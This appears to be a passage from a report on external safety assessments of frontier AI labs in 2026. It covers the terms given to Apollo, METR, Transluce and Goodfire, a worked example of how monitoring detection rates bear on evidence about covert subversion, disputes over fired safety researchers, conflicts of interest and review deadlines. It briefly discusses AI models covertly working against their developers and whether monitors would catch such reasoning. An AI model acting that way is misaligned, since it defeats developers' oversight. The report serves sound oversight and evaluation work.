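| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
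| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by rewarding desired behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's part is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

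Apollo's part comes closest to a safety case, because it will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A reviewer should consider how these claims depend on each other. Finding no attempts during internal use is good evidence only if someone would have detected them. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion, finding no attempts lowers that chance to about 1% when monitoring would reveal an attempt 90% of the time, but only to about 7% when it would reveal one 30% of the time. The announced terms include neither probabilities nor a rule for combining the four claims, although Apollo could add both to its reports.

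OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its own safety cases. Transluce will receive documentation for those safety cases, which it could use to check whether the alignment tests support the claims OpenAI bases on them. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the announced terms do not commit OpenAI to releasing its safety cases in a form that would let others redo the calculations.

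Apollo's publication terms are clearer than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal.

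Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that redacting the evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. A written model would reduce this problem without revealing secrets. Apollo could publish the claims, the rules and its confidence in each claim, and indicate which claims rest on redacted evidence. Readers who trusted Apollo less on those claims could then enter lower confidence figures.

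### The dispute over employee-like access

Several researchers objected that the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If other employees contact Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

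Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied that the company was giving "deep access" to its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

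The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Source code and training data may be enough to test a claim that OpenAI has written down, but talking to employees and reading their messages is more useful for discovering claims that nobody has written down, such as engineers' doubts about whether a test worked. Access to employees and their messages may therefore be more valuable for the missing-premise problem, which no calculation can solve.

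OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October made conversations with employees more sensitive. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but given no details. Another, Mikita Balesni, says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property.

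OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also says its investigation uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific about its reasons.

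The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, and the three researchers say this has already happened. An assessor who hears of no problems should therefore ask whether employees felt able to mention any.

### Money, time and legal duties

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's staff will have employee-like access, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the firm also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI products. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions.

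METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it gets free use of their products, and it acknowledges that this and its need for access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Bloomfield told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their career. The review of WASH-1400 had a similar problem.

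Developers also control how long a review lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to five working days for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the conditions. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months for a single round with no replies from the developer. Nobody could repeat that review in four days unless the developer supplied the structured argument and supporting documents at the start.

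In late September, executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary. NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluations and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them, but NPR overlooked Illinois SB 315, a state measure that requires audits.

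A legal requirement for outside review could stop developers from deciding whether a review takes place. For others to check the result, the law would also have to cover what the developer hands over and what the auditor may publish. Otherwise, an auditor could comply by reading a prose safety case and issuing a favourable opinion, without giving outsiders an argument they could recalculate.
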